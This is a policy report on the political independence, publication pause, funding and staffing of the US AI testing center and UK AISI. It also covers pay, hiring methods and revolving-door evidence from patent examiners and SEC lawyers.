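Hanretty and Koop treated rapid turnover of chief executives, especially around a change of government, as a sign of weak independence in practice. At least four people have led the US center since February 2024, and one of them held the job for four days.

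### The pause in publishing

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI, directing the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. The order also called for a voluntary arrangement for companies to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before a wider release.

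A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told the center to pause its public reports on models while the administration put the order into effect. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Journal relied on unnamed sources and expected the center to continue testing internally. A White House spokeswoman did not address the pause and said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

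There is a reasonable argument for keeping particular findings secret. The directive came as officials worried that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and a detailed report on what a model can do might help an attacker. This does not justify withholding everything, since testers can often publish a general conclusion without the dangerous details.

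Members of both parties objected. On 26 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible". Budd praised the center for showing the public how Chinese models compared with American ones and where they were insecure (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). In his letter of 13 August, Khanna complained, among other things, that the center's evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship, although Trump had told it to study both in his own AI Action Plan. However, the plan calls for publishing such evaluations "as appropriate", which leaves the decision to the administration.

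By November the Associated Press was reporting that the center had stopped publishing its research, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). That is too broad. NIST lists several items from after the June directive:

- an evaluation of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai
- a joint assessment with UK AISI of Kimi K3, another Chinese model
- an evaluation of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3
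- guidance on preparing for incidents during AI training and testing
- a draft on measuring "uplift", or how much AI adds to what people could do without it, open for comment until 22 February 2027

All three models are Chinese. The documented effect is therefore a partial halt in publication. The center still publishes methods and evaluations of foreign models, but its findings on new American models stay inside the government. Even if each published test is honest, the public can get a lopsided picture because it learns about the weaknesses of Chinese models but not American ones.

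That summer, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's models because of their cyber capabilities, then lifted the controls after about two weeks. According to Mitchell's *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns*, Anthropic announced that the center's researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That may well be what the researchers thought, but the public heard the government's finding from the company that benefited from it, while the center's own reports were on hold.

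The administration was also secretive about how it would use the tests. It finalized the voluntary testing framework in August but still had not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

### Closer to the White House

On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official documents (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). By 12 October the center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), presumably as a result. The change is awkward for a body that specializes in precise measurement, because researchers usually use "superintelligence" for something that surpasses human abilities. Some agencies still used "AI" in December (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence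 rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

A change in who manages the center matters more. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarizes a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. The report also said that Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the center six months earlier, which would have been around April, when Burns lost his job. If so, Cairncross was already involved in running the center when he helped to stop it from publishing, and the plan for October made an existing arrangement more visible.

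The Associated Press described a looser arrangement on 8 November. Two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions, said that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The Associated Press and the Information could be describing the same arrangement at different stages.

Critics fear that the White House will politicize the center's judgments about cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that its findings will be altered or suppressed to please the technology industry. The center's pause in publishing is some evidence of suppression, but nobody has produced an example of an altered finding.

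The direction of political pressure is also less predictable than the critics suggest. The administration has mostly given AI companies what they wanted, but it is on bad terms with Anthropic. An official who wanted to please the White House might understate the danger of one company's model and overstate that of another's. Officials competing with China could also prefer results that show Chinese models behind American ones.

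Others think moving closer to the president might bring the center prominence and perhaps money. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the move. Some evidence supports this view. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July, found that the center played only a minor part in the decision to restrict Anthropic's models. Fall received a briefing on what the models could do, and the center seems to have tested them only days before Anthropic took them offline, but the results apparently had little influence. The decision came out of a contest among senior officials and business leaders with access to the president.

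UK AISI is also close to the head of government, as its chief technology officer has advised the prime minister, yet it published an embarrassing account of its own July incident. In the US, however, the senior official who would listen to the testers is one of those who told them to stop publishing. The promised money had also not arrived by November, and moving three senior people out of a small center could leave fewer of them to supervise tests.

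### Ten million dollars and six duties

The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget according to the Associated Press. It also has a $10 million government loan spread over two years, so Transformer puts the center's 2026 funds at about $15 million and says UK AISI has almost six times as much. The two comparisons roughly agree, implying British budgets of about $80 million and a little under $90 million.

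The money has to pay for a long list of duties. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center is supposed to:

- develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry with voluntary standards
- make agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons
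- assess the abilities of American and rival systems and the state of international competition
- look for security flaws, hidden backdoors and foreign influence in rivals' systems
- work with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies on tests
- represent the United States abroad, including against foreign regulation it considers burdensome

UK AISI had more than three times the center's staff, according to Transformer. If that refers to the roughly 200 people UK AISI reported in June 2026, the center had fewer than 70. For a staff of 60, $10 million is about $167,000 per person, which has to cover computing and overheads as well as pay, unless NIST meets some of these costs from other budgets. Testing alone would probably occupy 35 to 45 people if the center covered as many subjects as UK AISI does. The center focuses on fewer subjects, but it also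 has several duties that involve no testing.

The shortage also has causes other than political control. Even in 2024, when President Biden supported the institute, NIST was short of money and had to ask Congress for $65 million to carry out its part of his AI order. In June 2026 the House Science Committee worked on the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would raise the center's funding to $20 million. The committee could not offer more because House rules barred it from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriations committee. A separate draft bill would authorize $100 million, but many Democrats opposed it because it would also override state AI laws, a provision that had little to do with the center.

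### What the law protects

Judged by Hanretty and Koop's questions about statutes, the center has almost no formal independence, although the Associated Press calls it "an independent division" of the Commerce Department. No law defines the center's duties, gives its director a fixed term, or limits the government's reasons for removing the director. Lutnick could therefore reorganize the center by announcement. The current acting director has no more job security than Burns had, because the president appoints the director of NIST and can dismiss whoever holds that post.

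Ordinary staff have more protection once they complete probation, which lasts a year or so. After that, career civil servants can usually lose their jobs only for misconduct, poor performance or a reduction in staff, and they can appeal to an outside board. These protections descend from the just-cause rule of 1912. Staff on probation have very little of this protection, and a new institute has many of them, which is why the February 2025 plan threatened so many of its staff at once. Hiring many new specialists together would create the same weakness again.

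A newer rule could also weaken job protections for experienced staff. In February 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which administers the federal civil service, finalized a category called Schedule Policy/Career for posts that influence policy. The office expected it to cover about 50,000 posts, or 2 percent of the federal civilian workforce. People in these posts work at will, so the government can dismiss them without the usual procedure, and they cannot appeal to the outside board. The rule forbids using the category for patronage but leaves each agency to enforce that ban on itself.

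A post loses its protection only when the president places it in the category. An engineer who builds simulated networks for cyber tests doesn't make policy in any ordinary sense. It would be easier to argue that people make policy if they draft national guidelines, recommend how to respond to a dangerous model, or work from the White House. The people most likely to give politicians bad news may therefore be easier to reclassify than the people who run the tests.

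*Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court's ruling on the Federal Trade Commission, changed little for the center because the center's director already had no protection from dismissal. The ruling matters more for bodies Congress might create. The draft bill with $100 million for the center would also move it out of NIST and have it license private auditors of AI models. If Congress protected the head of such a body from dismissal, the president could now cite the ruling to challenge that protection.

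Congress could still write the center's duties into law, as the AI Security and Innovation Act would do, and also require it to send its findings to congressional committees. This might do more good than tenure protection. None of the reports about June suggests that anyone had to be fired to stop publication, and even tenured engineers would have had no authority to release their results.

### Has the testing become worse?

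The effects on leadership and publication are well documented. It is much harder to say whether the center now tests models less well.

The center's work on GLM-5.2 shows no obvious sign of decline. It finished its assessment on 8 July, 22 days after the model's release and about a month after the reported pause. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives margins of error and refers readers to a full account of the methods. It also contains findings that an administration competing with China might not have welcomed. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable model that anyone could download, and it seemed better than other Chinese models at resisting hijacking attempts. The summary does not mention propaganda or censorship, which fits Khanna's complaint about what the center had stopped reporting.

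The joint work on Kimi K3 is also mildly reassuring, because at least one outside group of specialists, AISI, was willing to share responsibility for the finding that the model trailed leading American ones in cyber capability. In July, Christiano was still head of AI safety, more than two years after his appointment and despite several changes of director. Transformer described the center's technical talent as among the strongest in Washington.

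Transformer also found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their newest models listed several vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI and none discovered by the American center. This could mean that the center's tests are weaker. It could equally reflect its smaller staff, its use of classified settings, or the companies' choice of what to mention. Even if the tests are weaker, the difference in funding might explain why, without any political interference.

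Departures could eventually do damage, as they did when the savings banks in the ninth district lost their supervisors. The Associated Press mentions departures from the center but gives no number, and it isn't clear whether the people who left ran tests. The leadership changes are also recent, so a project that began under Burns's predecessor may have continued undisturbed through the summer, and specialists considering leaving may take months to find another job.

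A fair test would compare the center's results with UK AISI's on the same models, before and after April 2026, to see whether the center had started to miss more problems. The two bodies share research and tests under a formal agreement, so they may have the data. But outsiders can't make the comparison for new American models while the center's reports on them remain private.

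## What pay and hiring methods bring in technical specialists?

Governments compete for AI testers with the companies whose models the testers will examine, and they usually can't match the companies' pay. The Executive Office of the President conceded this pay gap for technical jobs in general in *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024). Pay still affects who applies and who accepts an offer. The hiring procedure matters too, because a good salary does little to bring in specialists if the people reviewing applications can't tell which applicants are good engineers.

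### What the jobs pay

The UK's AI Security Institute pays its technical staff a base salary that follows civil service grades, plus a "technical allowance". *Misuse Red Team*, an Institute vacancy notice that closed on 30 September 2026, puts most offers between £65,000 and £145,000, including the allowance. At the highest of five levels, the base is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395.

The allowance lets UK AISI pay far more than other public employers without changing the civil service's grades. In June 2026 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, offered a security researcher £45,505 to £51,465. UK AISI's lowest base salary is only £39,850, but the allowance raises it to £65,000. Specialists can also earn nearly as much as senior managers. For comparison, the Cabinet Office offered up to £163,000 for a director to promote AI across government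 departments (Civil Service World, *Cabinet Office offers up to £163k for AI innovation director*, 2026).

However, the top of UK AISI's salary range has risen only about 7 percent since 2023, probably no more than prices have. The Stack's *Britain wants Talent* reported salaries of £85,000 to £135,000 in the institute's first advertisements that year, and the top salary is now £145,000.

The US center offered an AI research scientist $120,579 to $195,200 in December 2025, according to NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*. Two months later, NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* listed a salary of $121,785 to $197,200. The top of each range matches that year's legal cap on most federal salaries. The British salary of £145,000 is about $193,000 at $1.33 to the pound, so the two governments pay their most senior testers nearly the same.

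The European Commission's 2026 call for AI Office staff gives job grades but no salaries. In 2023, The Stack found that job advertisements from OpenAI and Google DeepMind also left out salaries, describing pay only as "competitive". It also cited a 2018 New York Times report that OpenAI was paying researchers over $1 million.

| Employer and post | Date | Yearly pay before tax | What the figure leaves out |
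|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, safeguards researcher or engineer | September 2026 | £65,000–£145,000 | Employer's pension contribution, 28.97 percent of base salary |
| US center, AI research scientist | December 2025 | $120,579–$195,200 | Federal pension and health benefits |
| US center, frontier assessment | February 2026 | $121,785–$197,200 | Federal pension and health benefits |
| EU AI Office, technology specialist | September 2026 | No figure in the call | Allowances, and an EU tax that replaces national income tax |
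| OpenAI, researcher | 2018 | Over $1 million in a press report | How much came as salary, bonus or shares |

The OpenAI figure is about five times the top salary at either government institute, but it is old and probably describes only a few star researchers. An ordinary engineer would give up less by joining a government, though probably still a lot, especially if their company's shares are rising.

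### What higher pay buys

Competitive salaries had no clear link with corruption in the comparisons between countries, but they may still change who applies. The best evidence comes from Mexico, where in 2011 the government recruited 350 community development agents for poor and violent areas. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2012), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, randomly varied the salary advertised at each recruitment site.

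J-PAL's *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees* describes an experiment in which 65 sites advertised a salary of 5,000 pesos a month (about $500 at the time) and 41 advertised 3,750 pesos. The 2,254 applicants took a three-hour exam covering intelligence, personality and motivation for public service. The government then made job offers to randomly chosen eligible candidates, so the researchers could also measure how pay affected acceptance.

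Applicants at the better-paying sites scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on the intelligence test, enough to move a typical applicant up seven or eight places in a ranking of 100. They had earned 22 percent more in their previous jobs. They also scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on motivation for public service, which contradicts the common worry that better pay attracts people who care less about the public. Some applicants may have exaggerated their compassion to get the job, but applicants at the lower-paying sites had much the same reason to exaggerate.

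The higher salary raised the share of people who accepted an offer from 42.9 to 58 percent. To fill 350 posts, the government would need to make about 816 offers at the lower salary and 603 at the higher one. Dal Bó and colleagues estimate a labor supply elasticity of around 2, so a 1 percent raise lets the government hire about 2 percent more people.

We can't apply that number to AI testers. The higher Mexican salary was only a third above the lower one, and both were close to applicants' average pay in their last job, 4,276 pesos. Raising UK AISI's top salary by a third would bring it to about £193,000, or $257,000, still far below what OpenAI reportedly paid some researchers in 2018. The Mexican study also did not examine whether the more able recruits did better work.

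*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera, Davenport and Lee, 2020) describes an experiment in Zambia that followed recruits into the job. The government advertised a new community health post, stressing career prospects in some districts and service to the community in others. The career advertisements attracted applicants who were less public-spirited on average. But the government hired the most talented of them, who were as public-spirited as the recruits elsewhere. They did better work, and child malnutrition in their districts fell by 25 percent relative to the other districts.

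The Zambian result depended on the government turning away the weaker candidates that the advertisements also attracted. The result also suggests that an AI institute has little to lose by telling applicants how the job will help their careers. For someone on a two-year contract, that mostly means their career after leaving.

American financial regulators have tried to keep specialists by leaving the general federal pay scale. Congress let the main banking regulators set their own salaries in 1989 and gave the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) similar freedom in 2002, after many of its staff had left for better-paid work. Comparing departures before and after 2002 is a poor way to measure the change's effect, because the stock market had fallen sharply since 2000 and private finance had fewer jobs. The US center has only part of this freedom. According to NIST, the center's staff are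 paid under a separate system that links pay to performance, but advertised salaries are still capped at the federal ceiling.

### How a merit procedure can miss merit

An open competition free of patronage can still choose the wrong people. The U.S. Digital Service's *How SME-QA is Different* explains that in the usual American procedure, personnel staff review résumés and questionnaires to decide who is "minimally qualified". Applicants rate their own skills in the questionnaire, and a personnel officer who has never trained a model can do little more than look for the right keywords. An applicant who claims to be an expert at everything and copies phrases from the job announcement may therefore pass, while a better engineer who answers modestly may be rejected.

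In 2019 the U.S. Digital Service, then a technology team in the White House, tested an alternative with the Office of Personnel Management (OPM). IT specialists helped write the criteria, read the résumés and interviewed applicants by phone. Applicants had to pass two interviews to count as qualified, and personnel staff applied the legal preference for military veterans only after that. The U.S. Digital Service's *SME-QA Hiring Pilot Final Report* (2019) compares two departments' pilots with their earlier hiring.

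| | Health and Human Services | Interior |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified under the usual procedure | 124 (51 percent of applicants) | 73 (95 percent) |
| Selected by managers | 3 | 0 |
| Qualified in the pilot | 36 (22 percent) | 25 (11 percent) |
| Selected by managers | 7 | 13 |

Under the usual procedure, the Interior Department found nearly every applicant qualified, but its managers hired none of them. Across both departments, managers picked 3 of 197 people from the ordinary lists and 20 of 61 from the specialists' lists. They also made their first selections faster, 11 to 16 days after receiving the lists, compared with a government average of 37 days for a selection.

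These results are encouraging, but the Interior comparison uses only one earlier round of hiring, and the team that designed the method also evaluated it. Managers' choices are also an imperfect measure of merit, since managers may trust a list more because their own colleagues produced it. The report does not cover the recruits' work after they were hired.

This hiring method takes a lot of experts' time. The U.S. Digital Service's *Round One Pilots* reports an average of eight specialists working 57.5 hours each and two personnel officers working 115 hours each. The specialists' 460 hours are about three months' work for one person, time a small AI center would have to take from testing.

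The cost per hire falls as managers select more people from the same list. Each hire costs $6,692 if they select five people and $3,346 if they select ten. The average is $4,425 across employers and $10,561 for outside hires at federal agencies. The final report says that six selections bring the cost per hire down to the industry average, but by these figures it takes eight.

A more serious problem is that the specialists could not review large numbers of applicants. Both departments closed applications at the end of the day they reached 100, so the jobs were open for only two days. The U.S. Digital Service admits that this favors the fastest applicants and people with advance notice over the most qualified. A hiring manager's friend is likely to have advance notice, so a method meant to select on merit could again favor personal connections.

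Later pilots used the method more widely. By the U.S. Digital Service's count, 6,450 people applied, and specialists found 933 of them qualified. Managers selected 406, and 274 accepted offers. About a third of those selected had not accepted an offer. Some of them may have wanted more money or found another job first, which better interviews would not have prevented.

AI may help agencies handle the volume of applicants. In September 2026 the US government was about to test virtual agents as first-round interviewers, with transcripts going to hiring managers, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US government to use AI virtual agents*. This could let agencies accept applications for weeks. But someone who knows the field would still have to check that the agents ask useful questions and don't reject good candidates, because managers might never see the people the agents reject.

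### Who can apply to test models?

UK AISI has specialists assess its applicants. The US center instead has direct-hire authority, which the law allows for occupations with a severe shortage of candidates. NIST explains that under this authority, staff don't rate or rank applicants but send everyone who meets the minimum requirements to the official who makes the choice. Who gets hired therefore depends heavily on that official.

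To meet the minimum requirements, an AI research scientist needs a record of peer-reviewed research and must also show four basic competencies, including customer service. Reviewers read only the first two pages of a résumé. Applicants may answer four narrative questions, which nobody scores, and must certify that they didn't use AI to write the answers. The AI Security Institute allows applicants to use AI as long as what they submit is true and their own.

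In a separate notice, NIST seeks a cyber specialist for the center. Applicants need a degree in computer science, or one with enough mathematics and computing, and must already hold a top-secret clearance. The clearance is needed because the job requires immediate access to intelligence. But together the two conditions exclude brilliant self-taught hackers and probably most people who test models at AI companies.

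Both American notices also say that new hires may have to serve a one-year trial period, after which they lose the job unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping them "advances the public interest". Someone thinking of leaving a secure job in industry has to weigh that risk along with the lower salary.

### Two American hiring drives

President Biden started an "AI Talent Surge" in October 2023. Applications to the government's technology programs for AI jobs increased by an average of 288 percent in the following month. By the end of March 2024, agencies had directly hired more than 150 people. The Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force* puts total hires in the first year at around 250.

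Only some of these recruits could have tested a model, because the Executive Office of the President also counted people in "AI-enabling" jobs, including lawyers, product managers and recruiters. Agencies planned to hire more than 500 additional people by the end of the 2025 financial year, and reported needing over 350 more to meet current demand.

New staff also need adequate resources to do their work. In a survey of 161 federal employees at 36 agencies, about half said they lacked the data, software or computing power to build, test or audit AI. The sample is small and may not represent the whole workforce, but the result suggests that some agencies could hire an excellent tester and still be unable to test AI systems.

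The next administration cut technical staff before recruiting again. Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026) reports that almost 20,000 technology employees left government jobs in 2025 under pressure from the administration's downsizing. The government also closed 18F, an in-house technology team, in March 2025, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for 'Tech Force' federal hiring initiative* (2025).

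That December, OPM launched the US Tech Force to bring early-career technologists into government for two years. The goal for the first group was 1,000 people, possibly by the end of March 2026. By May, 10 had started work. The number reached about 60 in June and about 500 in mid-November, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). That is half the goal, and one recruit for every 40 technology employees who left in 2025.

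Low pay probably doesn't explain the slow start. Tech Force offers $150,000 to $200,000, so a recent graduate in the program can earn more than an experienced AI scientist at the bottom of the US center's range. The older U.S. Digital Corps starts its early-career fellows in Washington at $86,000, yet it and a program for senior technologists together received over 2,500 applications for AI-related jobs in two weeks in 2023.

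Candidates were also plentiful. In a memo of 2 June 2026, *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions*, OPM's director told agencies that 1,829 qualified technology candidates were available to hire (Kupor, 2026). That is about 30 times the number of Tech Force recruits then at work, though the total also covers other programs.

The delay was mostly inside the government. Personnel offices were not used to hiring from OPM's central lists, and the Energy Department's chief information officer complained that bringing people in took too long even after they were selected. Pete Waterman, who directs a federal program on cloud security, wrote in an August post that veterans' preference had made hiring difficult. FedScoop reports that the post led to his temporary suspension from work. This will probably discourage other officials from describing what is going wrong.

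Tech Force is also a limited guide to hiring AI testers because most of its work is in other areas. For example, OPM's director planned to have fellows look for health insurance fraud. An AI institute needs fewer people, but with rarer skills, so it could have both a shortage of candidates and slow paperwork.

The program expects many fellows to leave after two years, and its partner companies show applicants that industry will value the experience. The Digital Corps was instead designed to lead to permanent jobs. It graduated its largest class in July 2026 (Robles, 2026, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*), but as of May it had not taken on a new class since President Trump returned to office. *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs* (Newhouse, 2026) describes a House bill that would give technology fellows a faster route to permanent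 jobs. For AI testing, this could matter more than another increase in starting pay, because testers who leave after two years take much of what they learned with them.

### What can make up for a lower salary?

UK AISI has recruited people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so salary can't be all that matters to these recruits. On its careers page, AISI promises influence over how governments handle AI, plenty of computing power, early access to several companies' models, and freedom to publish and to pursue research "without product pressure". It also offers to sponsor visas for technical staff.

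A large developer can give its researchers more computing power than any government institute, and access to its own models long before outsiders see them. But it can't normally offer access to its competitors' unreleased models, so a researcher who wants to compare several companies' safeguards has a good reason to choose the institute. The institute's mission also appeals to people who worry about what AI companies are doing, and they may accept a large pay cut, like the zealots in Gailmard and Patty's model.

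Nobody seems to have measured how much salary an AI researcher would give up for better conditions. The Mexican experiment offers a rough analogy. Each extra ten kilometers between home and work reduced acceptance by 2.7 percentage points among people offered the lower salary, but made almost no difference among those offered the higher one. Higher pay made up for a longer commute, and J-PAL suggests that better conditions could likewise save a government money on wages.

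If so, political decisions that make an institute a worse place to do research also make its staff more expensive. Researchers build their reputations through published work, and the US center's pause in reporting on American models reduces their opportunities to publish. UK AISI's testers went 17 days without new American models, losing part of what had attracted them to the job. A government could try to compensate with higher pay, but the US center already advertises salaries up to the federal ceiling.

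## Does hiring from AI companies make overseers less independent?

The people best able to test a frontier model have often worked for a company that makes one. UK AISI and the EU AI Office have both hired from such companies. AI companies often pay partly in shares, so recruits may still own part of a company whose models they test. Recruits on two-year contracts will also need new jobs soon, and the same companies are obvious places to look.

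An institute that refused to hire people from AI companies would lose much of the experience that testing requires. If it hires them, it risks its industry independence, meaning how free its judgments are from the influence of the companies it oversees. These hires could be biased toward harshness as well as leniency, since a tester with shares in one developer could gain from a harsh report on a competitor.

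### Leniency or effort?

Most research on the revolving door, the movement of staff between regulators and the companies they regulate, concerns officials who leave. deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, set out two rival predictions. Under the "rent seeking" hypothesis, officials go easy on companies that might hire them, or spend their time making contacts instead of enforcing rules. Under the "human capital" hypothesis, employers want former officials for their expertise, so ambitious officials work harder to develop and demonstrate it, which makes enforcement tougher.

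Officials who hope for a job in industry can be lenient without making a secret deal. As De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) explain in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, a bribe needs an explicit agreement, which a whistleblower can expose. An official hoping for a job only has to notice what happened to earlier colleagues and follow the industry's norms. Because this involves no agreement, ordinary anti-corruption measures will not catch it.

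### Patent examiners

Examiners at the US patent office decide whether an invention deserves a patent. Many leave after a few years for much higher-paying jobs at the law firms that file applications. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) matched just over a million decisions from 2001 to 2015 with lists of licensed patent practitioners, which show where former examiners went to work.

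They wanted to know whether an examiner treated a future employer better than other firms. Their strictest equation is roughly:

chance of a patent = examiner's usual rate + firm's usual rate + effect of the year + 0.0845 if the firm later hired the examiner

The last term means that examiners were about 8.5 percentage points more likely to grant a patent to a firm that later hired them. An examiner who would normally approve 67 of 100 applications would approve about 75 of 100 from a future employer. With the margin of error, the increase is between roughly 3 and 14 points. The equation already accounts for generous examiners and for firms with unusually good applications, so neither can explain the gap. Examiners also could not choose easy applications from their favorite firms, because the office assigns applications more or less at random within each specialist unit.

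An examiner might still have thought highly of one firm, approved its applications for that reason and later gone to work there. Tabakovic and Wollmann tested this by looking at firms that had not hired the examiner but were in the same ZIP code as the firm that had. Examiners who wanted to work in that area would have seen these firms as possible employers, and they approved about 5 percentage points more of these firms' applications.

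Examiners who later left were also more generous to firms near their old universities, whose location helped predict where they would move. Those who stayed at the patent office showed no such pattern. The favoritism toward future employers was strongest in years when firms were hiring. Patents that examiners granted to future employers received 21 to 27 percent fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that examiners approved some weaker inventions.

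This is strong evidence of leniency, though not of explicit bargains. Tabakovic and Wollmann warn against concluding that the government should restrict where examiners work next. The prospect of a better job may attract talented people and make them work harder, and Tabakovic and Wollmann cannot weigh those benefits against the bias with their data.

### Securities lawyers

deHaan and colleagues reached a more reassuring result for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. They followed 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false company accounts between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the study, 31 percent of the lawyers had joined private law firms.

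The researchers judged how tough enforcement was by how much money the SEC collected, whether prosecutors also brought criminal proceedings, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive personally. Lawyers who later joined private firms won larger damages in cases that involved damages, but otherwise did not differ clearly from their colleagues.

The difference was larger for lawyers who joined firms that specialized in defending clients against the SEC. deHaan and colleagues measured specialization by how often a firm represented the defense in the cases they studied. A one-unit increase in this measure was associated with 28 percent higher damages, a 6.8 percent higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4 percent higher likelihood of charges against the chief executive. The firms with the most use for SEC expertise had apparently hired the lawyers who had been tougher enforcers.

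Talent could explain part of this. The best lawyers may win the toughest outcomes and also get the best job offers, in which case the revolving door takes good people away without making anyone work harder. deHaan and colleagues controlled for experience and elite education, but these are crude measures of a litigator's ability. They argue that whether talent or incentives explain the result matters little for policy, because the SEC gets tough enforcement from these lawyers either way. But an agency deciding whether to restrict departures would need to know whether the lawyers who stay would work less hard.

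Some evidence also suggested leniency. Enforcement was weaker on some measures when lawyers who later joined specialist firms worked in Washington, close to senior officials, or when the firms they joined already employed many former SEC staff.

The study's largest gap is that it examines only what happens after the SEC files charges. An SEC lawyer could help a future client earlier by not pursuing an investigation. Michael Smallberg of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, told The New York Times that his group had found contacts between current and former staff long before litigation (*Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*).

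### Why the two jobs differ

The studies partly answer different questions. Tabakovic and Wollmann compared how the same person treated different firms, while deHaan and colleagues mainly compared lawyers who left with those who stayed. An SEC lawyer could be tougher than average overall and still go easy on one favored firm.

But the jobs also reward different behavior. A junior patent examiner decides largely alone, and Tabakovic and Wollmann describe the supervisor's review as mostly a "rubber stamp". The firm that filed the application sees the examiner's name and gains directly from approval. SEC lawyers usually work on a case with colleagues, in open court, against experienced opponents, so a defense firm looking for a good litigator can see which of them win.

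AI testers have something in common with both. Developers employ people to break their own models' safeguards, so a government tester who finds a serious flaw also demonstrates a skill that developers pay for. That should encourage effort. But the company also benefits if an official describes the flaw mildly in a public report or advises a minister that the company has fixed it, and neither takes special skill. Leniency therefore seems more likely among the senior people who write conclusions and decide what to publish than among the engineers who run tests.

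The conflict may also be sharper in AI. In both American studies, the future employers were law firms, which represented many clients. An AI tester's future employer may be the developer itself, and only a handful of developers are at the frontier.

Past jobs could matter too, because people who spent years at an AI company may sincerely share its view of which dangers are serious. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, call earlier research on departing SEC staff inconclusive and propose a different source of capture, which CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) summarizes as cultural bias that division heads may bring with them. deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between SEC lawyers who had come from private firms and those who had not, but they had only 195 observations for this test and did not study senior leaders.

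### Access that a company can withdraw

An institute that hired nobody from industry would still depend on AI companies if it needed their permission to test models, as UK AISI and the US center do. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the UK institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. According to Computer Weekly, another committee of MPs was already worried in 2024 by reports that the institute could not get some models for testing before release.

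In September 2026, the institute missed the chance to test several models. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only. Kelly (2026) reports in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that the company gave the model to similar American organizations but not to UK AISI, the first time it had left the institute out of pre-release testing. The White House's temporary request to withhold new models then covered Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

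The Office of the National Cyber Director made the request, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official gave two reasons: the government wanted to secure American systems first, and "they're American companies".

This episode shows that testers can lose access overnight, but it is weak evidence that companies use access to influence them. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to expand access to Mythos 5.1, so the pressure seems to have come from the government. UK AISI has also published findings that embarrassed the companies that give it access, including its account of what Anthropic's and OpenAI's models did in July. Still, an institute could soften a report without any threat because it wanted to see the next model, and outsiders would probably never know.

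A legal right to test models would reduce this dependence. The EU AI Office has had one since August 2026, but American states have not gone as far. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it gives no state body a right to test models. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also relies on written safety plans and incident reports.

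Britain may move closer to the European approach. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. The clause could be hard to enforce because most developers of the strongest models are American or Chinese. Britain could threaten their British sales, but a company might respond by launching there later. If Washington turned its September request into a legal order, the company could not obey both governments.

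### Outside-funded staff in the Biden White House

Officials can also have ties to AI companies through their previous employers. In April 2026 the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* described such a case. Jason Matheny, who founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, held senior posts in the Biden White House in 2021 and 2022. He brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET to work on AI policy, using a law that lets agencies borrow specialists from universities and think tanks.

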